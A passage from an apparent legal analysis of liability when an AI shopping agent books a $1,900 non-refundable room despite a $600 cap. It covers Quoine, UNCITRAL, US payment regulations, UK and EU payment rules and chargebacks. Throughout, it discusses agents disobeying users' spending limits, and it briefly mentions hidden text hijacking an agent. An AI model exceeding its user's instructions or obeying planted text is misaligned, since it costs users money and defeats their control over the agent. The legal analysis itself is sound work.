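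The ruling doesn't bind courts outside Singapore. It also concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and an AI agent may not be deterministic. The majority's test can still apply when a user's agent makes the mistake, because the merchant's knowledge is what matters in that case, and an ordinary booking website is usually deterministic.

Suppose a hotel lists its last room at $19,000 to keep the listing active, without expecting anyone to take it, and an agent books it. The hotel would probably keep the money, because its position is close to B2C2's. If the hotel then discovers that agents keep booking the room by mistake and leaves the price up to collect more, users could challenge the later bookings. The majority said that knowledge gained after the software was programmed also counts if whoever runs it lets it continue in order to exploit the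 mistake.

Users would still have to show the right kind of mistake. An agent that reads $19,000 as $190 has made one, because the price is a term of the contract. If the agent reads the price correctly but ignores the user's cap, the user has only misjudged how the agent would behave, much as Quoine's customers misjudged its platform. The majority in *Quoine* left open whether equity covers such a mistake. If it doesn't, a merchant that knew the agent had disobeyed its user could keep the profit, as the party that stayed silent about the other side's mistake did in *Statoil*. That is hard to defend when the merchant has lost nothing by relying on the order. A merchant that tricks the agent with false terms or hidden text is in a weaker position, because a deceived buyer can usually cancel.

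Quoine broke its contract by reversing the trades, even though it was right that the prices were absurd. A marketplace or payment company that wants to undo an agent's obvious mistake therefore needs a contract term that allows it.

### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike the *Quoine* majority's test, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems.

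Like the American statute, the model law allows software to form contracts that no person has reviewed. It attributes an automated action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, control over the system's settings and benefit from the action can help to identify that person. In the hotel example, that is almost certainly the user. Other law governs any claim against the provider.

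Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this rule. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the person who used the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. Article 8 applies even when the system read the price correctly, so it avoids the difficulty over terms and circumstances in *Quoine*.

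The user in the hotel example could probably meet the first condition. Few people would expect an agent to spend three times its limit, although a provider's warnings about errors might weaken that argument. The user would fail the second condition because the hotel didn't know about the limit, but would meet it if the hotel had accepted the booking after receiving a mandate that showed the $600 cap. The double booking by Meta's Muse is harder to judge, because two rooms in one name for the same nights could be deliberate.

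A non-refundable room at $590 probably falls outside article 8. According to the guide, the drafters were concerned with outcomes that the person would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A user who would have paid $5 more for a refundable room will struggle to show either.

B2C2 might have lost under article 8, since a reasonable trader could have known that nobody expected to pay 250 times the market price. But the article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have pointed to the clause that made filled orders irreversible. A hotel could also try to exclude article 8 in its booking terms, though consumer law might prevent this. The parties can't, however, contract out of the American right to cancel a typing error.

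### The arguments for and against binding the user

The main argument for holding users to these purchases is that merchants have to be able to rely on orders. If guests could cancel a booking because of an instruction the hotel never saw, a guest who later found a cheaper room could claim that the agent had exceeded its limit, and the hotel would struggle to check the claim. Some merchants would then refuse agents' orders. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to use their existing fraud controls to block agents if they can't prove that a user authorised the purchase.

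Another argument rests on fairness. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that people who choose to act through agents should not escape the consequences by doing so. The user chose the agent, gave it standing permission to pay and benefits from the time it saves, so the user should also bear the cost of its errors.

This argument is weaker for software than for human agents. An employer can question and retrain an employee, but a user can't inspect or repair a provider's model. The provider can, and it also profits from the service, so by the same reasoning it should bear part of the loss. The traditional rule also let principals recover their losses from a human agent who disobeyed them, so a court that holds the user to the booking without any such claim treats the user more harshly than the rule treated principals.

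The merchant's need to rely on orders doesn't justify letting it profit from a mistake it noticed. That need is also a weak reason to enforce the purchase when the user reports the error within minutes and the hotel can easily resell the room. Holding the user to the full $1,900 would then protect the hotel's profit on a sale the user never wanted, while a cancellation fee would cover its real costs.

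The case for binding the user is stronger when the merchant had no reason to suspect an error and has relied on the order. If the user were not bound, a hotel, for example, would in effect have to insure its guests against faults in software it neither chose nor controls. This justifies paying the hotel, but it doesn't explain why the user, rather than the provider, should bear the final loss.

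## Debit, credit and wire payments under United States law

Even if the user owes the hotel $1,900 under contract law, the user's bank may have to refund the payment. American payment law has its own tests, which differ for debit cards, credit cards and wire transfers. Financial lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

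### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rules that implement it, protect consumers who pay from a bank account. They cover debit cards, automatic bank debits and apps that store money, such as PayPal and Venmo, according to NAPSA's *Fraud in Banking System* (2025).

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. Apparent authority doesn't count, so it makes no difference that the hotel reasonably trusted the order. So far the law favours the user, because the agent had no actual authority to book a non-refundable room for $1,900 and the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised.

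The user must also have received no benefit, which could be harder to show. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), by a lawyer who writes for banks, uses the example of an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets. A consumer who eats them has benefited, and so has a user who sleeps in the $1,900 room. If the user rejects the room as soon as the confirmation arrives, the only possible benefit is an unwanted right to stay, which a court might well disregard.

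The law limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. When a thief steals a debit card, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, but the consumer bears later transfers only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have stopped them. More than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, the consumer bears all further losses that a report would have prevented.

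Benton (2025) gives an example in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A consumer discovers on Monday that a card has been stolen but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The consumer loses $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, for a total of $500. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the consumer would have lost only $150.

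Nobody lost or stole a card in the hotel example, so the $50 and $500 limits may not apply. Under the official examination procedures that Benton reproduces, the consumer's liability is then zero if they report the transfer within 60 days of the statement. The bank can't increase that liability because the consumer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card, so choosing an unreliable agent shouldn't increase it either.

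Section 1005.11 of Regulation E sets the timetable for a complaint. The user has 60 days from the statement to report the error, and the bank then has 10 business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it gives the user a provisional refund while it investigates. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it finds no error, it can take the refund back. A user could have the $1,900 back within two weeks and lose it again two months later.

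### The furnished-device exception

The user's main obstacle is an exception to the definition of an unauthorised transfer. If the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. In the regulation's terms, the consumer has "furnished" an "access device". The official commentary applies the exception even when a relative or colleague exceeds the authority the consumer gave. Someone who lends a cousin a debit card to book a $600 room therefore has no right to a refund from the bank if the cousin spends $1,900.

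Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers AI agents. The law firm Goodwin treats the matter as largely settled in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, reasoning that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the matter "unclear, at best", but warns of an "access device trap" that could leave consumers with the whole loss. Lande worries instead that banks may end up paying for the agents' mistakes.

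Part of the dispute is whether software is a "person". Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI model is neither. This seems to help the consumer, since the exception covers only persons, but the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the transfer and it was not unauthorised.

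The user's best argument is that the provider made the payment through its software. The provider is a company, so it counts as a person, and it had no actual authority to spend $1,900. The bank will answer that the user furnished the access device to the provider. The user therefore can't win just by showing that software is not a person. The outcome probably depends on whether sharing a token counts as furnishing an access device.

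A user who types a debit card number or banking password into an agent's settings has clearly furnished an access device, which Regulation E describes as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers. It is less clear whether the user has furnished one when the agent pays with a token, as in ChatGPT Wallet, where the card network creates a token for the agent's purchase. The user could argue that a token locked to the agent isn't an access device because the consumer can't use it, or that the network supplied it. The bank would respond that the user supplied the real card and that the token is only another way to access the same account.

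The bank has the better argument if the token has no spending limit, because the user still gave the agent the power to spend from the account, just through a different form of credential. The user's position is stronger if the network or the issuer promised to restrict the token to $600. The user then furnished access to only $600, and the other $1,300 left the account because the payment system failed to apply the limit. A cap typed into the agent's chat window doesn't help the user in the same way, since the bank never agreed to enforce it.

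The exception also doesn't apply when someone obtains the access device through fraud or robbery, so a user should get a refund if a thief takes over their agent account. Lande asks whether a consumer could claim that the provider fraudulently induced them to share a card by implying that the agent wouldn't order 260 of the same item. That claim would be difficult to make unless the provider knew its promises were false. Hidden text that hijacks a genuine agent is a harder case, because the user willingly gave the provider access but never dealt with the attacker.

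### When the provider has a bank's duties

Section 1005.14 of Regulation E could make some providers handle these complaints themselves. It applies to a company that provides an electronic transfer service without holding the consumer's account, if the company issues a debit card or other access device for that account and has no agreement with the bank about such access. The company then has nearly all the duties of a bank under Regulation E, including investigating errors and refunding unauthorised transfers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists these duties in its *Agentic Payments Playbook* as something developers need to consider.

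A provider might issue its own payment code to each user and collect the money by automatic debit from the user's bank. Under the official commentary, the general rules of the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries such debits, do not usually count as an agreement between the provider and the bank, so section 1005.14 could apply. The section is less likely to apply to a token that Visa creates with the issuer's participation, because the issuer has agreed to honour it. A provider could therefore avoid the section by using the card networks.

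If the section did apply, the user would complain to the company that holds the original instruction. A wrong payment by the provider's own agent might also count as the provider's error, even if it was technically authorised. The furnished-device exception would then matter less. But this argument rests only on the text, and a court could decide that an accurate charge from the hotel was not an error.

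### Banks' terms on AI agents

On 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo added a section on third-party agents to its online banking agreement. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), several of the largest American banks also tightened their terms within a short time while building their own AI assistants.

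Such a clause probably has little effect on a consumer's rights under Regulation E. Benton notes that a bank can't use a contract to increase the consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, and the statute doesn't let consumers waive their rights. If the $1,900 payment is unauthorised under the statute, Wells Fargo can't use the clause to treat it as authorised. If the furnished-device exception applies, the bank can hold the consumer liable without the clause.

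The clause could still matter in practice, because a customer who reads it may not complain, and a bank employee may reject a complaint without checking the statute. The clause also covers business accounts, which Regulation E does not protect. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents are unfair.

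### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. As with debit cards, the issuer must prove that the use was authorised. But a credit card issuer can rely on actual, implied or apparent authority, whereas only actual authority counts for a debit card. The user's working token may be enough to show apparent authority. Goodwin thinks the test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Under the official commentary, a cardholder is also liable if they give the card to someone who exceeds the authority given, a rule much like the furnished-device exception.

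The no-benefit test applies to credit cards too, and courts can apply it strictly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. Because of that payment, he could not claim that charges on the account were unauthorised, even if a third person had made them.

Credit cards still give the user a second way to dispute the charge. Under Regulation Z, a billing error includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer or the consumer's designee did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must receive the user's written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

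The hotel is ready to provide the room it advertised, so the user can't easily claim that it failed to deliver as agreed. The user has a better chance of claiming that they never accepted the room, at least if they reject it immediately. The issuer might answer that the agent was the user's "designee" and accepted the room by booking it. The user could reply that ordering something is different from accepting it on delivery. State law determines what counts as acceptance, and the answer is unclear for a hotel room booked by software.

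A billing-error claim is stronger when the merchant is at fault. If the hotel's page promised free cancellation and the hotel then refused to cancel, the user did not get the service as agreed. The claim is much weaker when the agent made a poor purchase within its scope. The official commentary excludes disputes over the quality of goods that the consumer has accepted, and a user who merely regrets a non-refundable room at $590 has received what the agent ordered. Goodwin nevertheless expects some consumers to present such regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery.

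The user can also raise the same claims and defences against the issuer as against the hotel under section 1026.12(c) of Regulation Z, but must first try in good faith to settle the dispute with the hotel. The purchase must be for more than $50 and, in most cases, must have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of the user's address, which can exclude travel bookings. The user can recover only the amount still unpaid on the purchase when the issuer or the hotel first learns of the claim, so a user who has already paid the card bill can recover nothing under this rule.

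This right lets the user assert against the issuer a claim they already have against the hotel, but it doesn't create a new one. In the hotel example, the user's complaint is about the provider, so they can't raise it against the issuer under this section unless the provider itself sold the room.

### Why the merchant usually pays

When a card dispute succeeds, the issuer refunds the cardholder and usually recovers the $1,900 from the hotel through a chargeback. Regulation Z makes the issuer responsible to the cardholder, but the card networks' private rules generally let the issuer pass the loss to the merchant. The Consumer Bankers Association describes chargebacks as "typically liability-neutral for issuers" but expensive for merchants.

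The issuer therefore has little reason to fight a plausible complaint, because granting the refund keeps a customer and the hotel pays. The hotel can contest the chargeback, but it doesn't know what the user told the agent. Too many disputes can also lead to penalties or cause the acquirer to drop the merchant. Goodwin notes that large merchants may be able to make the provider cover these losses by contract, but small ones probably can't.

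The result can be unfair to the hotel, especially if the user complains too late for it to resell the room. The provider loses nothing unless a contract or a lawsuit makes it contribute.

### Wire transfers and business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs most wire transfers and many electronic payments by businesses. Regulation E generally exempts consumers' wires, although one court has held that the exemption may not apply in every case (Sanchez-Adams, 2025, *Fraud in Focus*, testimony for the National Consumer Law Center).

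Suppose a company's agent wires the hotel $1,900 for the room. Under Article 4A, the bank and the company can agree on a security procedure, such as a digital key or a call to confirm large payments. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to pay, even if nobody authorised the order. The company can avoid paying if it proves that the order came from someone whom it had not entrusted with its payments and who had not gained access through its systems. This exception can protect the company against an outside hacker but not against its own agent, so the company will almost certainly bear the loss.

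The company can, however, protect itself in advance by giving its spending limits directly to the bank. The bank must also follow any written agreement or instruction from the company that restricts which orders the bank will accept. A company whose bank has agreed to reject any hotel payment above $600 could challenge the $1,900 payment if the bank let it through.

Section 4A-205 covers orders that mistakenly pay the wrong recipient, pay more than the sender intended, or duplicate an earlier order. The official commentary gives the example of an order for $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The sender can avoid paying the excess if the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the sender followed it, and the bank would have caught the error had it also followed the procedure. The bank can then try to recover the money from the recipient.

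If the bank had agreed to check amounts against a $600 limit but skipped the check, the company could argue that it owed only $600. The bank would then have to bear the other $1,300 or pursue the hotel. The bank would probably reply that the order contained no mistake, because the agent meant to pay $1,900 for a room that cost $1,900. The company could answer that the test under section 4A-205 is what the sender intended, and that the company is the sender. The company's case is easier if an agent wires the money for one booking twice and the bank ignores an agreed check for duplicates. The company then shouldn't have to pay for the second transfer.

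The company must tell the bank about such an error within a reasonable time, and no later than 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. Otherwise the company is liable for any loss the bank proves the delay caused.

### Private rules or a new statute

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulations E and Z and could settle much of the dispute over AI agents by revising their official commentary. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments and had shown no intention of doing so soon. The bureau does not appear to have issued any since. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, also found none as of November.

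The Association's white paper argues that immediate legislation is unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. It points to the card networks, which chose to offer cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments even though the law allowed a charge of $50. A small minority at the Association's symposium wanted legislation, while others worried that early rules would lock in the wrong answers.

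The history of card payments partly supports this argument, because private rules can change faster than statutes and can cover companies that Regulation E doesn't. But the networks adopted zero liability to persuade people to use cards, and merchants helped pay for it through their fees. New systems may compete on price instead. The white paper warns that agents could send payments through cheaper cryptocurrency networks with weaker protections. The Association also represents banks, which would pay more if Regulation E clearly covered agents' mistakes.

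Consumer advocates would rather change the statute. In testimony to Congress in September 2025, Sanchez-Adams asked lawmakers to extend it to consumers' own mistakes, such as entering the wrong amount or recipient, and to wires and cryptocurrency payments. She argued that companies would do more to make payments safe if they shared the losses. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged members of the House Financial Services Committee to monitor how consumer law applies to agents and to reject industry requests for safe harbours, which it said would shift the cost of misconduct to the people it harms.

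*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Waters, 2026), proposed in June 2026, shows how such changes might work. It would have limited the furnished-device exception to a "natural person", though only for members of the armed forces. A bank could no longer have used the exception when the user had given an AI provider access. The amendment would also have removed the no-benefit test, treated a consumer's mistake as an error, and let debit card users dispute goods they had not accepted. The drafters may not have had AI in mind, since a 2024 bill in Congress on payment scams used the same words.

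The change would help the user in the hotel example, but a transfer would still be unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. A bank could therefore still argue that the agent was only the consumer's tool. The wider definition of an error might then protect the user, if a court counted the agent's mistake as the consumer's own.

The amendment would have split the loss evenly between the bank that sent the payment and the bank that received it, or $950 each for the hotel room. The bureau could have written rules to include other companies that issue a means of payment. If those rules covered the provider, each of the three would have paid about $633. That would give the provider some reason to prevent the error. Charging the provider the full amount would give it a stronger reason, and would make more sense when the agent broke a clear instruction.

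The table shows the possible results for the $1,900 room under current law. It assumes that the user hasn't stayed in the room and that the hotel doesn't sue for the price after losing a dispute.

| Payment and legal result | User's loss | Who bears the rest | User's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit, user furnished the access device | $1,900 | Nobody | Must withdraw the agent's authority before the booking |
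| Debit, unauthorised transfer | Probably $0 | The bank, unless it recovers the money from the hotel | 60 days after the bank sends the statement |
| Credit, authorised and no billing error | $1,900 | Nobody | None that would help |
| Credit, unauthorised use | Up to $50 | The issuer at first, then usually the hotel | Report at once; 60 days from the statement to use the billing-error procedure |
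| Credit, room not accepted | $0 | The issuer at first, then usually the hotel | Written notice within 60 days of the first statement |
| Business wire, bank followed the security procedure | $1,900 | Nobody | Must restrict the bank's authority before the payment |
| Business wire, bank skipped an agreed error check | $600 | The bank bears $1,300, unless it recovers it from the hotel | A reasonable time, up to 90 days after notice of the payment |

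## Payment protections in Britain and the European Union

The test in European payment law is whether the payer consented to the payment. The EU set the rules in its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. Britain copied them into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU. The same rules cover debit cards, credit cards and bank transfers. Unlike American law, they contain no express exception for a customer who gave someone else the means to pay.

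### Consent, proof and refunds

A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form the payer and the bank had agreed on. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. The bank's record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent.

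The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of fraud. The payer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the payer may bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU. A payer who was grossly negligent with the card or its security codes can bear the whole loss, but gross negligence means much more than ordinary carelessness.

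In the hotel example, the user would argue that they consented to spend $600, not $1,900. The bank would reply that the agreed form of consent was the use of a valid token, and that nobody had told it about a cap. That reply fails if the agreed form was the user's own fingerprint and the agent paid without it.

British practice is less generous to customers than the wording of the rules suggests. According to Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, may treat payments as authorised if the customer gave someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN. This is close to the American exception, but the ombudsman often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

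A less familiar rule may suit the hotel example better, because it allows refunds for some payments that the payer authorised. The payer can claim a refund of a payment made through the merchant, such as a card payment, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given past spending and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks from the charge to claim, and the bank then has ten business days to refund the money or explain its refusal.

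A user who gave an agent standing permission to pay for travel specified no exact amount, and could not reasonably have expected to pay three times the cap. The bank could answer that the agent specified $1,900 at checkout on the user's behalf. But a bank that relies on the standing permission to show consent will struggle to deny that the permission left the amount open. The user would still need the provider's record of the instruction as evidence.

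### Why a fingerprint binds the payer

Banks in Britain and the EU must apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments that a payer starts. The payer must supply two of three things: something only they know, such as a PIN; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A fingerprint check on a registered phone supplies two. For an online payment, the payer must also see the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and that payee.

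Coyle explains that consumers usually consent at this point, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. A user who approved the $1,900 payment with a fingerprint therefore can't credibly deny consent. The user also can't rely on the rule on unexpected amounts, because the approval specified the amount.

The screen doesn't have to show that the room is non-refundable. Under payment law, the test is whether the user consented to the payment, and a user can consent while misunderstanding the purchase. The law therefore doesn't protect a user whose agent books a non-refundable room at $590.

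A bank that should have applied the check and did not generally has to refund the user. Exemptions cover small payments, payees the user has marked as trusted and, in the EU, low-risk online payments of up to €500. None of these exemptions would normally cover a $1,900 booking at an unfamiliar hotel. If the user authenticated an agreement with a merchant at the start, as with a subscription, the merchant can charge the card later without a new check. That arrangement doesn't suit an agent that chooses the merchant afterwards.

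The rules therefore push providers towards asking for the user's approval at the checkout, as Meta's Muse does. A provider could avoid this by letting its agent read the user's text messages and enter the bank's codes itself. The bank's records might then look as if the user had approved the payment. The user could truthfully deny approving it, but the bank might argue that giving an agent access to the codes was gross negligence. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that agents challenge the assumptions behind strong authentication.

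### Section 75 and credit cards

Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a British credit card user with a claim against a seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation has the same claim against the card lender. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The customer doesn't have to pursue the seller first, and can claim for further losses as well as the price.

Section 75 would help if the hotel had closed, or had promised free cancellation and then refused it. It doesn't help with the $1,900 room, because the hotel broke no promise and there is no claim for the lender to share. (The 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't help either, as it excludes hotel bookings for specific dates.)

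How the agent pays can also weaken a good claim. Section 75 depends on a link between the customer, the lender and the seller. If the provider buys the room itself and then charges the user's credit card, or uses that card to fund a separate virtual card, the lender may argue that it never financed a purchase from the hotel.

A user might have a stronger claim by treating the provider as the seller. Suppose the user paid £200 by credit card for a year's use of the agent, and the provider broke that contract by letting the agent ignore the cap. The lender would be liable for the provider's breach, and the claim could include the money lost on the room. A subscription at $20 a month would probably fall below the £100 minimum. The claim would also depend on what the provider promised.

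Even without section 75, credit card users are usually better placed during a dispute. Coyle notes that issuers commonly suspend the disputed amount and stop charging interest on it while they investigate. With a debit card or a bank transfer, the money has already left the user's account.

### Paying the hotel by bank transfer

If the user approves a $1,900 transfer in a banking app, they have authorised it. The hotel usually receives the money within seconds, and there is no chargeback. A bank must make reasonable efforts to recover money sent to the wrong account, but that duty doesn't apply here because the hotel's account was the right one. The user would have to either ask the hotel to cancel or claim against the provider.

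An AI agent could also start the transfer itself through open banking, which lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's account at another bank. PSD2 calls such a company a payment initiation service provider. The law firm Ashurst points out that a company offering an AI agent that makes payments may need a licence to provide this service.

The licence would bar the company from altering the amount or the payee. If a payment was unauthorised, the user's bank would have to refund it first. If the company was responsible, it would then have to compensate the bank, so in the hotel example the final loss would fall on the company whose agent exceeded the cap. But the user would still have to establish that the payment was unauthorised. The company could also argue that it altered nothing, since its agent chose $1,900 from the start and the bank sent that amount.

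### Britain's scheme for scam victims

British law treats a transfer as authorised even if a fraudster tricked the customer into sending it. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these authorised push payment (APP) scams. The requirement covers consumers, very small businesses and charities that send money within Britain by Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, or by CHAPS, which handles large transfers.

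The scheme began with a limit of £85,000 per claim. The sending bank pays the victim, normally within five business days, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank then repays the sending bank half of the reimbursement. This gives the receiving bank a financial reason, largely absent before, to look for criminals among its own customers.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning about the payment or failing to report the scam promptly. It can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from that scam.

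Customers reported about 438,300 claims in the scheme's first 18 months, of which 301,500 were in scope, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost, and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care.

The scheme also seems to have reduced fraud. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, an economic consultancy, to compare scams before and after the change. The consultancy's *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 and that the firms with the most fraud before the change improved most. This is what one would expect if banks were responding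 to the cost of refunds.

The true effect could be smaller. Frontier Economics studied only the first year and could not draw conclusions about long-running scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the review undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed.

### When the fraudster tricks only the agent

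The scheme doesn't cover the $1,900 room, because the hotel deceived nobody. Suppose instead that a criminal sets up a website for a hotel that doesn't exist, and the agent pays the criminal $600 by bank transfer. The user never saw the site and had no false beliefs about it.

The scheme's rules require the fraudster to have deceived or manipulated the consumer. Coyle warns that a payment by a deceived agent may count as authorised even though the user made no real judgment about it. Coyle also warns that the loss could be left uncovered by payment law, consumer protection and product liability.

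The user could reasonably reply that if the bank treats the agent's decision to pay as the user's own, it should treat the agent's false belief the same way. Otherwise the agent stands in for the user only when that saves the bank money. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, someone can make a false representation to a machine, but that rule concerns the fraudster's guilt, not the bank's duty to refund. The user could also argue that permission to book real hotels did not extend to a fake one. If that argument succeeded, the payment would be unauthorised and the user wouldn't need the scheme.

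An approval screen would help the user in this case. If the agent had shown the fake hotel's name and the user had approved the payment, the fraudster would have deceived the user too, and the scheme should apply. Compared with a user who lets the agent pay alone, a user who approves each payment could therefore have more protection against a fake hotel but less against an overpriced real one.

The gross-negligence exception is also hard to apply to agents. A bank may show a warning such as "this could be a scam" before it sends a transfer. If the agent dismisses the warning, the user hasn't ignored it, but the bank has done its part under the scheme. A bank could reduce the problem by sending warnings to the user's phone and holding the payment until a person answers.

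### The EU's new regulation

The EU is about to replace most of PSD2's rules on payments with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably from late 2028.

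The articles on consent and spending limits don't mention AI agents but would affect them. Under article 49 of the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), a payment is not authorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. The user in the hotel example could argue that the provider did this. The bank would answer that the user had consented to the provider paying for travel, so the new wording doesn't settle whether exceeding a spending cap cancels consent.

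The preamble helps the user a little more, because it says that a record of strong authentication should not necessarily be enough to prove that the payer authorised a payment, and that courts should consider the conditions in which the customer consented. A user whose agent had shown a false total on the approval screen could rely on this, though it would be harder for a user who approved a correct total without reading it.

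Article 51 would do more to prevent the loss. Banks will have to let customers set a limit per payment or per period for each means of payment, and will have to refuse any order above it. If the user gave the agent its own card with a $600 limit, the bank would have to block the $1,900 booking. By default, a limit raised remotely takes effect only after four hours, so an agent with access to the banking app could not raise its own limit and spend the extra money immediately.

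These limits cover only amounts, so a bank can't use one to require a refundable room. A user who lets the agent share an everyday card would also have to accept the same cap on other purchases.

The regulation also gives consumers a full refund when a fraudster tricks them by posing as their own bank, unless they were grossly negligent. This protection is narrower than the British scheme and wouldn't cover the fake hotel, whether it fooled the agent or the user. According to the preamble, refunding every fraudulent payment would cost banks too much and make customers less careful. Frontier's results weaken the claim about carelessness, since British losses fell after banks began to refund most victims. But they don't show whether customers became less careful, because better checks by banks could have hidden the effect.

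### British plans for agent payments

Britain has not yet decided whether to change its rules. In March 2026 its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of payment firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). That month the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

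In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, the UK government accepts that the 2017 rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI" and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It has already committed to removing the detailed requirements for strong authentication from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

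More flexible rules could let a user authenticate a set of limits once and leave the agent to pay within them. The FCA would then have to say what happens when an agent breaks a limit. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) suggests asking whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, as well as whether the payment passed the technical checks. The law firm thinks few people would trust agents if users bore every loss from a technically valid payment, and that providers might find agents uneconomic if they had to pay for every unexpected result.

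The $1,900 room is an easy case under Ashfords' test because the agent broke two explicit instructions. The consultation also proposes giving licensed companies a legal right to lodge a mandate with a user's bank for a series of varying payments. If that mandate included the $600 cap, the bank could reject the booking before any money moved.

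## Card-network rules and the records that settle disputes

Payment law determines what an issuer owes its customer, but the card network's private rules determine whether the issuer can then take the $1,900 back from the hotel. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have begun to adapt their systems to AI agents, but they differ on who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

### The steps of a chargeback

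A chargeback starts when the user tells the issuer what is wrong with a charge. Visa and Mastercard usually allow 120 days to do this, according to Seamless Chex, which sells payment services. For something the user receives later, such as a hotel stay, the period can start on the date of the stay. The issuer often gives the user a provisional credit while the dispute continues.

The issuer then has to choose a dispute category. If the user says "I never authorised this", the issuer files a fraud claim (Visa code 10.4 or Mastercard code 4837). If the user accepts that the agent made the booking but complains about the result, the issuer files a consumer dispute, such as Visa's 13.3 ("not as described") or Mastercard's 4853. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) says the same purchase can fall into either category, depending on what the cardholder claims. Neither network's public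 guides contain a code for an agent's mistake, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

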